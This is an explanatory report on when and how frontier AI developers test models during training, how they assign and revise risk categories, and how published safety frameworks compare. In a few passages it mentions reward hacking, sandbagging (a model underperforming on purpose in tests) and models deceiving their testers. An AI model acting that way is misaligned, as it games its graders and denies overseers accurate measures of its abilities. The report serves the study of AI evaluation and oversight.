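# Testing AI Models at Each Stage of Training and Changing Their Risk Category on New Evidence

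## How a frontier model is trained and what a risk category is

An AI model's risk category can change before its developer releases it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, OpenAI moved Astra into its highest risk category for cybersecurity.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies test their models for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computer systems. A model's risk category is the level the company assigns it in one of these areas of danger. Under the company's own published rules, a higher category generally requires stronger protections. Companies test each model repeatedly because training lasts for months and the model changes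 throughout.

### The stages of training

A language model consists of a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed calculation that uses them. The calculation takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text, code and other data through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The algorithm is minimizing the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gives that token a probability of one quarter, the loss on it is about 1.39. The loss falls to about 0.69 at a probability of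 one half and to 0 at a probability of one.

A model can learn chemistry or programming without anyone choosing it as a subject, because knowing some chemistry makes chemistry papers easier to predict. A dangerous ability can therefore develop without anyone intending it. The loss doesn't show which abilities the model has gained, because it is a single average over all the text.

During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, partly so that training can resume from the latest copy if the hardware fails. A checkpoint is also a complete working model, usually weaker than the final one, and testers can run it like any other model.

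The base model is the model at the end of pretraining. It has most of the factual knowledge that the finished product will have, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It does not consistently follow instructions or refuse them.

Post-training is everything the developer does to the base model after pretraining. It usually starts with fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses. The model starts to behave like an assistant as it learns to answer requests, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge and adds less to the knowledge itself.

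In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, often many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that checks whether the model's code runs, or a second model that judges the quality of an answer. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Because this requires a way to score answers but no examples of correct ones, a model can learn to do better than the examples it was trained on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models produce a long chain of thought before they respond, and through training they learn to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model.) Reinforcement learning can also teach bad habits such as reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical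 capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to collect high rewards without achieving the intended outcome.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to predict when new abilities will appear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) observed that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that the company was releasing better models more often as a result. A developer that tested only the base model would miss any abilities that reinforcement learning added later.

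Much of a model's safety training also happens in post-training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training (alignment means that the model acts as its developers intend). A checkpoint halfway through reinforcement learning may already be very good at finding software flaws but still lack the restraint of the released version.

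OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In internal deployment, the company's own staff work with the model, for example as a coding agent that writes and runs software. The weights may hardly change, but the model can now affect real code and company systems. In external deployment, or release, the developer opens the model to customers and adds more software to screen requests and watch for abuse. Training may continue after release. OpenAI warns in its system card that the scores it shows for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it launched.

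### What the tests are for

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Testers might give the model a program with a known flaw and check whether it can write working code that exploits it. If the model refuses, they learn something about its tendencies but very little about whether it could have written the code.

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sorts safeguards into protections against malicious users, protections against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions), and security controls, which among other things make the model's weights harder to steal. A safety framework is the published document in which a company states which safeguards each threshold requires.

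Under the Preparedness Framework, which governed Astra, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI calls these areas "Tracked Categories", but in this report "risk categories" are the levels within them, High and Critical. OpenAI tracks an area only if it offers a plausible path to severe harm and the relevant ability can be measured. The harm must also be out of reach with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Areas that don't meet these criteria go on a second list for further research, which includes nuclear threats and sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than it would in real conditions.

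A model is in the High risk category if it significantly increases existing risks, and in the Critical category if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

For example, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The baseline for comparison is a person with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

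In this definition, "counterfactual" means that help doesn't count if a determined person would have found the same information anyway. The fixed year gives every model the same baseline. If testers compared each new model with the previous one, every model might look only slightly more helpful than the last, and none would ever reach the threshold. "Novices" reflects OpenAI's concern about more frequent terror attacks by people outside any government. "Known" leaves the invention of new threats to the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human help.

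A model that reaches High in this area needs security controls that meet the High standard, and it needs protections against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. OpenAI prioritizes tests of biological ability because the potential harm is greater, and it uses them as the indicator for the whole area.

That threshold is written in words and includes no number. Testers can't give a model to a few hundred novices and count how many weapons they build, so they have to use indirect measures, such as questions about laboratory procedure, and then argue about what the scores mean. Much of the difficulty in assigning categories comes from deciding whether a test score meets a threshold like this.

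### Capability and risk

Suppose two companies hold identical copies of a model. One keeps it on an isolated machine, and the other puts the weights on the internet for anyone to download. The copies have the same capabilities but pose different risks, because risk also depends on who has access, which safeguards are in place, and what the rest of the world can do to attack or defend.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this distinction. Google first assesses the risk a model would pose without safeguards, mainly by testing its abilities against set levels. If the model has reached one, Google assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place. For misuse, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted similar harm before, and what other public models can already do. Google reasons that releasing its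 own model probably adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and poorly protected.

That is reasonable for any single release, but less reassuring as a general rule, because if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Google partly acknowledges this, writing that its measures will effectively reduce risk for society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

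OpenAI also separates capability from risk, which is how it could release Astra despite its Critical label. The label describes what the model can do, and the decision to release it rested on a judgment that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

### The category systems compared

OpenAI now uses two systems of risk categories. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses numbered tiers and exists to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. In biology and cybersecurity, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the other system's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. But the framework sets a far lower bar for harm, covering risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

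Microsoft has its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025, which grades models on a four-step scale from low to critical.

Anthropic's system has changed the most. Its AI Safety Levels were named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the standards attached to these levels as sets of technical and operational measures, so a model's level referred to the protections around it. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next set of measures. The company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

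Anthropic (2026) released version 3 of the policy in February 2026, saying it had learned a great deal about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and regular Risk Reports with provision for outside review. The fixed AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards, were central to the old policy and now appear in an appendix of notes.

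| System | Levels | Areas | What a level describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High, Critical | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | What a model can do or help someone do |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers 1 to 3 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control. Manipulation has no tiers yet | Mostly the same abilities, restated for legal purposes |
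| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Low, medium, high, critical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy | The degree of risk in each area |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels, with lower Tracked Capability Levels for some risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | The minimum abilities needed for a path to severe harm (for tracked levels, a lesser but still significant harm) |
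| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | AI Safety Levels until version 3, which moved the weight to Risk Reports | Catastrophic risks generally | Under the old levels, the protections a model must have |

These labels aren't equivalent. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Google's cyber level depends on whether the model gives attackers enough help to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google calls this a capability level, but judging it also requires estimating how many attackers there are and how well defenders will cope. One of Google's levels for AI research is reached only when the model *has been used* to speed up AI progress substantially, which no test of a checkpoint could establish in advance.

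The companies also disagree about when a category takes effect. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. When a model reaches one of Google's misuse levels, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. It explicitly does not require them for internal use or further development, although it still expects adequate security for the weights. If testers found halfway through training that a model could break into hardened systems by itself, the finding would affect the training run under OpenAI's rules, but under Google's cyber rules the main consequences, apart from security, would come only at release.

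### Where the frameworks came from

Tying safeguards to tested abilities took its present form in 2023. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI credits METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with first proposing responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, well before its models came near the levels described in it, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The first version had four levels, from low to critical, which OpenAI later cut to two. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024.

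The same month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Microsoft signed the commitments and published its framework before the Paris summit.

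The commitments were voluntary, but California and the European Union have since written versions of them into law. The documents also keep changing. On 18 August 2026, while Astra's category was still unsettled, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during both training and deployment.

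## What sets off a test during development

Developers save far more checkpoints than they can test thoroughly. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its members' practices, testers can compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days. Examining a model near a capability threshold more closely takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise questions. Studies that simulate a whole attack may take too many resources to run on every model.

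Companies need rules for when to test a model. The trigger can be growth in training computation, the passing of time, the end of a training stage, a forecast, or a change in who can use the model and with which tools. Most companies combine several of these triggers.

### Growth in compute

Models usually become more capable as developers use more computation to train them, so the amount of computation added since a model's last test is a rough measure of how much more capable it has become. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run.

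Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the computation it would have taken to train a model without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and proposed to track it through measures such as loss on a test set.

To estimate a new model's effective compute, a developer can train a series of models of different sizes with the old method and plot each one's loss against the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The points usually lie on a smooth curve. The developer then measures the new model's loss on the same text and uses the curve to find how many operations the old method would need to reach that loss. Suppose the old method gives a loss of 1.80 after 10²⁵ operations, 1.75 after 2 × 10²⁵ and 1.70 after 4 × 10²⁵. If a better method reaches 1.70 after only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵. This is four times the effective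 compute of the old model trained with 10²⁵ operations, although training the new model took only twice as many operations.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) required testing after a smaller increase in compute. OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after training. This included testing whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

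If a run's effective compute grows sixteenfold, from 10²⁵ to 16 × 10²⁵ operations, Anthropic's fourfold rule triggers two tests, at 4 and 16 × 10²⁵. OpenAI's twofold rule triggers four, at 2, 4, 8 and 16 × 10²⁵, if "more than 2x" is treated as exactly 2x. In general, when compute rises by a factor *R* and a test is due at every *k*-fold increase, the number of tests is ln *R* / ln *k*, rounded down.

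If training runs at a constant speed and the method doesn't change, the gaps between these tests get longer. If the whole run lasts 100 days, it passes 10²⁵ operations after about six days. The fourfold tests then fall on day 25 and day 100, 75 days apart. A twofold rule adds tests around day 12 and on day 50.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it kept the fourfold step but used it to help decide which models needed a thorough assessment. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic first ran a preliminary check on each model. If effective compute had risen fourfold since the last thorough assessment, the company began a new one, which it hoped to finish within about a month. A model with a smaller increase needed no further testing unless six months of other improvements had accumulated or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, asked for it.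 If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were ready.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer has the compute trigger. Under this version, Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already publicly analyzed. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly". This rule covers only publication, and the policy no longer sets a fixed schedule for the tests behind the analysis.

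### Why effective compute is hard to calculate

The calculation involves guesswork even for pretraining. A new frontier model is usually better than anything its developer has trained with the old method, so the developer must extend the old curve beyond its last measured point. The result also depends on the choice of text. A model trained on a lot of extra code might look eight times ahead on programming but only two times ahead on chemistry. In version 2.2, Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. Anthropic called this an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

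Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because it doesn't reward the model for predicting text. A model can get much better at finding software flaws without getting any better at predicting the next token, so a developer who relied on the loss would miss the improvement.

Counting operations directly doesn't solve this. During reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating attempts, many of which fail, and there is no fixed way to convert these operations into an equivalent number of pretraining operations. Anthropic's 2025 definition covered only the improvement in a pretrained model, and the company said it had no metric for the gains that came later.

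A model's performance can also depend on how much computing time it gets when someone uses it. Many models do better if they can write a longer chain of thought or make several attempts. The same weights might fail at a task with one minute of computing and succeed with an hour. A rule based on training compute can't account for this difference, because training compute is the same in both cases. A developer could convert the higher score into an equivalent amount of training, but the result would change with each task and time limit.

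A compute trigger is therefore most useful during pretraining, and it misses more as a larger share of progress comes from elsewhere.

### Elapsed time

Testing on a fixed schedule catches some of what a compute-based rule misses. In 2023, Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024, explaining that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

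Anthropic estimated that the computation used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year from about 2018 to May 2024. It estimated that better algorithms added a further 2.8-fold a year and, informally, that better post-training added a further threefold. Multiplied together, these make about 35-fold a year, a rate that produces a fourfold rise in less than five months. Post-training alone, at threefold a year, adds a factor of only about 1.7 in six months.

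Based on average figures, six months was therefore a reasonable interval for post-training alone. But testing at fixed intervals protects least when progress is much faster than average, and a new technique can produce a large improvement within weeks.

Microsoft also repeats its screening tests at least every six months to detect gains from fine-tuning and tools. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model.

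### Stages of training

Microsoft ties its tests mainly to the stages of training. Under the February 2026 version of its framework, Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment" during pretraining, after pretraining, after post-training and again before deployment. A leading indicator is an easily run measurement used to spot signs of a dangerous capability before anyone tests for it directly. Microsoft's benchmarks cover six general abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long-context reasoning, spatial understanding, autonomy with planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. If a model performs at the frontier, Microsoft then tests for the dangerous capabilities themselves.

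A benchmark qualifies for this screening only if the best models typically score below 70 percent. If they already scored 95 percent, even a huge improvement could add only five points, and testers might not notice it. The benchmark must also measure an advanced ability such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application such as predicting financial markets, and it must contain enough questions to average out the randomness in a model's answers.

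Screening by general scores can miss a model that is unremarkable overall but very good at one dangerous thing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models with similar general scores may differ in narrow areas that matter for risk. Microsoft intends to move its screening towards more direct tests as these improve. It doesn't specify how many times it will test during pretraining, so a single check at any point in a run of several months would satisfy the rule.

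Microsoft also runs the screening when fine-tuning of its own or another company's model uses more than a third of the computation that went into the base model. If it doesn't know that figure for another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

Microsoft's threshold of a third is high. In 2023, Anthropic counted a dangerous ability against a model if post-training that cost less than 1 percent of the original training could bring it out. A fine-tuning project thirty times as expensive could still fall below Microsoft's threshold. Microsoft regularly screens its most advanced models, which reduces this risk, but a smaller project on another developer's model could go untested.

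Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, though it may skip this for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers. It also assesses checkpoints before the first release "as appropriate". For later versions of the model, Google checks various checkpoints at the end of a post-training run for material changes in capability. For this check, it uses the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and sometimes light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. It repeats the full assessment if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

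Whether developers can wait until just before release to test a model depends on the risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to a model, so developers can test for it close to release. That is too late for a model that acts on its own or deceives its testers, because it could cause trouble while still in the laboratory. It is also too late for a model that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated attacker stole its weights during training.

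### Forecasts

OpenAI abandoned its twofold rule in April 2025 with the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It still tests every frontier model before external release, but it commits to testing during development only if its forecasts and threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm) indicate that the model could pose a severe risk before release. In that case, it selects "an appropriate checkpoint" for the test. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, decides unclear cases. OpenAI did not include the end of the twofold rule in the list of twelve key changes it published with the new version.

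A company can act on a forecast before a training run starts, which is a big advantage over the other triggers. The Frontier Model Forum describes research and testing teams working together to identify runs that may produce a large jump in capability. The teams consider the planned computation, any major improvement in algorithms, and whether the company intends the model as a major launch in its most capable series.

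If a forecast falls far below a model's actual capabilities, it may not trigger the test that would reveal the error. Quick measurements during training can partly fill this gap. Some developers track benchmark scores or the model's skill at predicting text throughout a run, and investigate any sharp departure from the usual pattern. An unexpectedly low score may also be worth investigating, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

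A company can also act on a forecast without waiting for a test result. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported that OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a high risk and preparing layers of safeguards. This helps the company prepare for a model that reaches High, but it leaves open whether a model has reached the higher Critical level.

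### Changes in access and tools

A model may need a new test when it gains access to tools, even if its weights haven't changed. Giving a command line to a model that could previously only write code for an attack lets it run the code, read the error message and try again, perhaps hundreds of times.

OpenAI applies its framework again when a significant change in deployment means that its earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. The framework also covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier. It covers minor updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability too, though someone must measure the update to find those gains.

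Microsoft similarly repeats its deeper assessment after a material change in a deployed model's risk profile, such as a new option to fine-tune it. Anthropic must include an internal model in its next Risk Report if it deploys the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analyzed publicly.

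The table sets the main rules side by side.

| Policy | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4x rise in effective compute | Every 3 months | None fixed |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | 4x rise | 6 months of accumulated post-training gains | Request by the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; significantly greater risk from an internal one |
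| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x rise | None fixed | Before, during and after training; major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None | None | Before release; at a chosen checkpoint if forecasts justify it; changed access or features |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Fine-tuning above one third of the base model's compute | At least every 6 months | Four stages of development; material change in risk |
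| Google, April 2026 | None | None | Before first external release; capability check after post-training |

### The safety buffer

A model keeps improving between tests, so it could acquire a dangerous ability before the next one. To catch this in time, a developer can set tests to trigger an alarm at a level of ability below the dangerous one. The gap between the two levels is called the safety buffer.

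The alarm level, *A*, and the dangerous level, *D*, can both be expressed in effective compute. In the worst case, a model is just below *A* at one test and triggers no alarm. If tests occur at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the model can reach almost 4*A* before the next one. If later post-training that the testers had not applied adds another fivefold increase, the finished model could reach almost 20*A*. To keep it below *D*, the developer must set *A* no higher than *D*/20. With tests at every twofold increase, *A* could be as high as *D*/10.

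The fivefold figure is only an illustration, since the real gain from post-training varies a great deal between tasks.

In 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer. With tests at every fourfold increase in compute, that left a factor of 1.5 for training that continued during testing. In the 100-day run described earlier, testers who started on day 25 would have twelve and a half days before compute grew by 50%, which is close to the couple of weeks that a careful examination can take.

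A sixfold buffer is too small to cover a large gain from later post-training. Anthropic therefore planned to fine-tune the checkpoints before testing them and to use close to its best elicitation techniques, so that the buffer had to cover only what the testers failed to bring out. If they missed a fivefold gain, the buffer would have needed to be thirtyfold (4 × 1.5 × 5).

Calculating the buffer is easier than turning it into a test score. Testers would need to know what score to expect from a model 20 times below the danger level, and they have no dangerous model to work backwards from. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, writing that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence. Instead, it informally estimated how much the results would improve with further training and better elicitation before the next round of testing.

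Google keeps the idea but doesn't give a number. It designs its "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress becomes too fast for the buffer, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

### Fixed intervals or judgement

Anthropic's experience with the three-month rule is the best evidence against a tight schedule. Fine-tuning a checkpoint and having experts examine it takes time, and a team that is always preparing for the next deadline has less time to improve its tests. This supports a longer interval, which Anthropic initially adopted, but it doesn't show that a company is better off with no interval at all.

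False alarms are a more serious problem, especially with a large buffer. At Anthropic's estimated pace of 35-fold a year, a twentyfold buffer equals about ten months of progress. A company could therefore face demands for stronger safeguards most of a year before it had a dangerous model.

How much this matters depends on what a company must do after an alarm. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause training unless it had already put the next level of security in place. If it found the tests too cautious, it could design new ones, but it couldn't resume training until it had amended the policy with the board's approval. At Microsoft, a high score in the screening only leads to more testing. A false alarm adds days or weeks of work, so the company can screen often and use a low threshold.

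Judgement suits unusual situations better than fixed rules do. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to study model behavior and check its safeguards. No compute or calendar trigger in its framework required this. A fixed rule might have let the run start and then required a test partway through.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell when the company should have selected a checkpoint for testing and didn't. If a policy requires a test at every doubling of training compute, employees, auditors or a regulator with access to the figures can identify a missed test as a breach. Under a policy that requires a test when forecasts justify one, the people who want the run to continue can always argue that the forecasts didn't justify a test.

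Fixed rules are also easiest to keep when progress is slow. At 35-fold growth a year, effective compute doubles about every ten weeks, and any acceleration makes tests due even more often. The rule therefore requires the most testing when a surprise is most likely, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to drop it. OpenAI's twofold rule lasted 16 months, and Anthropic's fourfold rule lasted almost two and a half years. When OpenAI replaced its rule, it was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. That was a reasonable motive for changing the tests but a weak reason for giving up the schedule, because automation also makes frequent testing easier.

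It is probably sensible for developers to run cheap automated tests on a fixed schedule and use judgement about when to run expensive ones, with a maximum time between the expensive tests. Microsoft comes closest to this. Its screening would be more convincing if it included some direct tests of dangerous abilities and set a minimum number of checks during pretraining.

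## Testing a model during and just after pretraining

Testers can't examine a pretraining checkpoint the way they would a finished assistant. Like the base model, it often continues a question instead of answering it. Scores also rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next for no meaningful reason, and they are usually lower than they would be if the developer had ended training properly at that point. Testers have partial remedies for all these problems, but most of the published evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks in math, coding and general knowledge, and very little comes from tests of dangerous abilities.

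### Why an unfinished model is hard to test

*No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a model with 30 billion parameters (weights), gives an example of such a reply. When someone asked a pilot version for a dinner recommendation, the model wrote a multiple-choice question of the form "Does this sentence make sense?" and answered that instead. The developers traced the behavior to a batch of repetitive questions in the training data. A tester who asked this model about viruses and got nonsense back would learn very little about how much virology it knew.

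Tasks that require tools are harder still. A coding agent has to write each command in an exact format, read the result and carry on, often for dozens of steps. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) found that base models mostly can't do this. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, their success rate stays near zero even with many attempts. Yet some of these models become good coding agents after post-training, so evaluators can learn almost nothing from a score of zero at this stage.

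Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked at the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points among them, although the models had almost finished training. The team also trained models that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their data. Benchmarks that were noisy between these runs were generally also noisy between checkpoints of one run, so a developer can estimate the noise from checkpoints it already has, without paying for a second run.

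Yes-or-no questions can be especially unreliable tests. *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped the BoolQ benchmark because its models kept switching between favoring one answer and favoring the other. If 60 percent of the correct answers are "yes", a model that switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" falls from 60 to 40 percent accuracy without forgetting anything.

The number of questions is a separate source of error. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Near 50 percent accuracy, that is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4 points with 500. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a team choosing between checkpoints from reinforcement learning saw its best scores on a 36-question test fall by 7 to 11 points when it used 500 samples. The scores fell because the highest one usually reflected luck as well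 as ability. Adding questions shrinks this error, but it doesn't remove the jumps between checkpoints, which come from real changes in the weights.

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of several checkpoints. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) does this across the second half of training because the differences it measures on a grammar test are only a few points, less than scores vary within a single run. Heineman and colleagues found that smoothing scores over time made it easier to predict, at almost any point in training, which of two models would score higher at the end.

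### The effect of the learning rate

Noise can raise or lower the score of a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, but a high learning rate mostly lowers it. The learning rate sets how far the algorithm moves the weights after each batch. Developers keep it high for much of pretraining so that the model learns quickly, but this makes the weights keep overshooting a good setting instead of settling into it. Developers lower the rate only near the end, which lets the weights settle and improves scores.

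To measure such a checkpoint fairly, a developer can copy it and train the copy for a while with a falling learning rate, but this takes extra computation each time. Merging checkpoints takes less. The developer averages the weights (not the scores) of several recent checkpoints, so that the bounces partly cancel. According to *MaP* (2025), averaging *N* checkpoints can in theory cut the variance of this noise by up to a factor of *N*. The full reduction requires the checkpoints' errors to be independent, and neighboring checkpoints usually have a lot in common.

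*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, found that merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary ones while the learning rate was constant. The gap narrowed once the developers began lowering the rate, as one would expect if merging and lowering the rate have much the same effect. *WSM* (2025) reached a similar view and found that merging tends to work better with more closely spaced checkpoints, although saving them takes up storage.

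For a safety test, an understatement of 2 to 4 points is worse than random variation of the same size, because averaging more scores won't remove the understatement. If a developer has set an alarm at 50 percent, a model whose raw checkpoint scores 47 percent may already be past it.

### Loss and the probability of the right answer

The most basic test measures the model's loss on held-out text, which the developer has kept out of the training data. The test works even if the model can't follow instructions, because the model only has to predict the next token. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can measure perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) on scientific or technical text before ordinary benchmarks become usable.

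Models divide text into tokens differently, so losses per token aren't always comparable. Testers can convert them to bits per byte, where lower is better. For example, dividing a loss of 1.39 per token by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives 2 bits per token. If the average token is four bytes long, that is 0.5 bits per byte.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, as long as they shared the same training corpus, tokenization and architecture. On some tasks, though, performance improved only after the loss fell below a certain level.

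In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Du and colleagues later redefined emergence in terms of loss. Under their definition, a checkpoint at a loss of 2.1 may show no sign of an ability that appears at 2.0, and extrapolating from earlier scores wouldn't reveal it. A developer can use loss to place a new checkpoint on a known curve of scores against loss, but can't use that curve to find the threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown. The curve may also no longer hold if the training data changes.

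Testers can measure a particular ability more directly by using the probability the model gives to the correct answers on a test. This shows progress that accuracy doesn't. If the probability of a correct multi-step solution rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still almost always fail the problem, but the solution's negative log probability falls from about 20 bits to about 10.

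Heineman and colleagues compared the two approaches on 30 benchmarks using the signal-to-noise ratio. Signal is the gap between the best and worst of a group of comparable models, and noise is the variation among the last checkpoints of one model, both relative to the average score. They also checked how often two small models ranked in the same order as two larger models trained on the same data. The table shows some results for the usual score (accuracy or a similar measure) and for bits per byte.

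| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct order, usual score | Correct order, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder math) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |

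The usual scores on the two math tests were useless for this purpose because they ordered the pairs about as well as guessing, which would get about half of them right. The biggest improvements came on tasks that small models can hardly do. Early in training, models will often struggle just as much with dangerous-capability tests, so bits per byte is attractive for those tests too.

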